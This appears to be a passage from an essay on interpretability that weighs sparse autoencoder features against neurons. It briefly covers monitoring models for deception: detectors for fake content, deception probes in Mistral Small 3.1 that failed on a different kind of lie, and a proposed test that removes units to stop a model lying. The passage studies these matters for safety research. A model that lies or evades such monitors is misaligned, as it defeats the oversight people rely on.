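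Defenders of SAEs can argue that they are useful without claiming that features are the model's true parts. In reply to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their errors, and added that nobody yet knew how to judge their quality. Makelov and colleagues found that editing the model with some SAEs trained on their name-completion task worked about as well as editing it with directions computed with full knowledge of the task. Anthropic was still publishing new kinds of SAE in June 2026, in a post by members of its Fellows program who call SAEs "a valuable tool".

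A feature can be useful even if no behavior depends on it. In the SAE comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers found features for fake content that nobody had specified in advance, and suppressing them changed the model's behavior in some tests. Even if suppression had changed nothing, the search would have produced a hypothesis worth testing. Monitoring requires even less, because the feature only has to activate before a problem occurs, not cause it.

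When researchers have labeled examples of what they want to detect, Google DeepMind's results favor a simple probe over SAEs for monitoring. Similarly, the neurons that Shone and Dunlap tested detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. A monitor that relies on correlation can also fail when the situation changes, as the deception detectors in Mistral Small 3.1 did on a different kind of lie. SAE features have a clearer advantage when researchers don't yet know what to look for, though neurons with good descriptions may now be competitive there too.

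A comparison would help settle whether features or neurons are better units to remove. Researchers could take one set of prompts on which a model lies, choose the most influential features and the most influential neurons by the same measure, and remove each group with edits of equal size. If removing the neurons stopped more of the lies and did no more damage, the result would favor the critics. If neither removal worked until the researchers also held the compensating layers fixed, self-repair would matter more than the choice of units.
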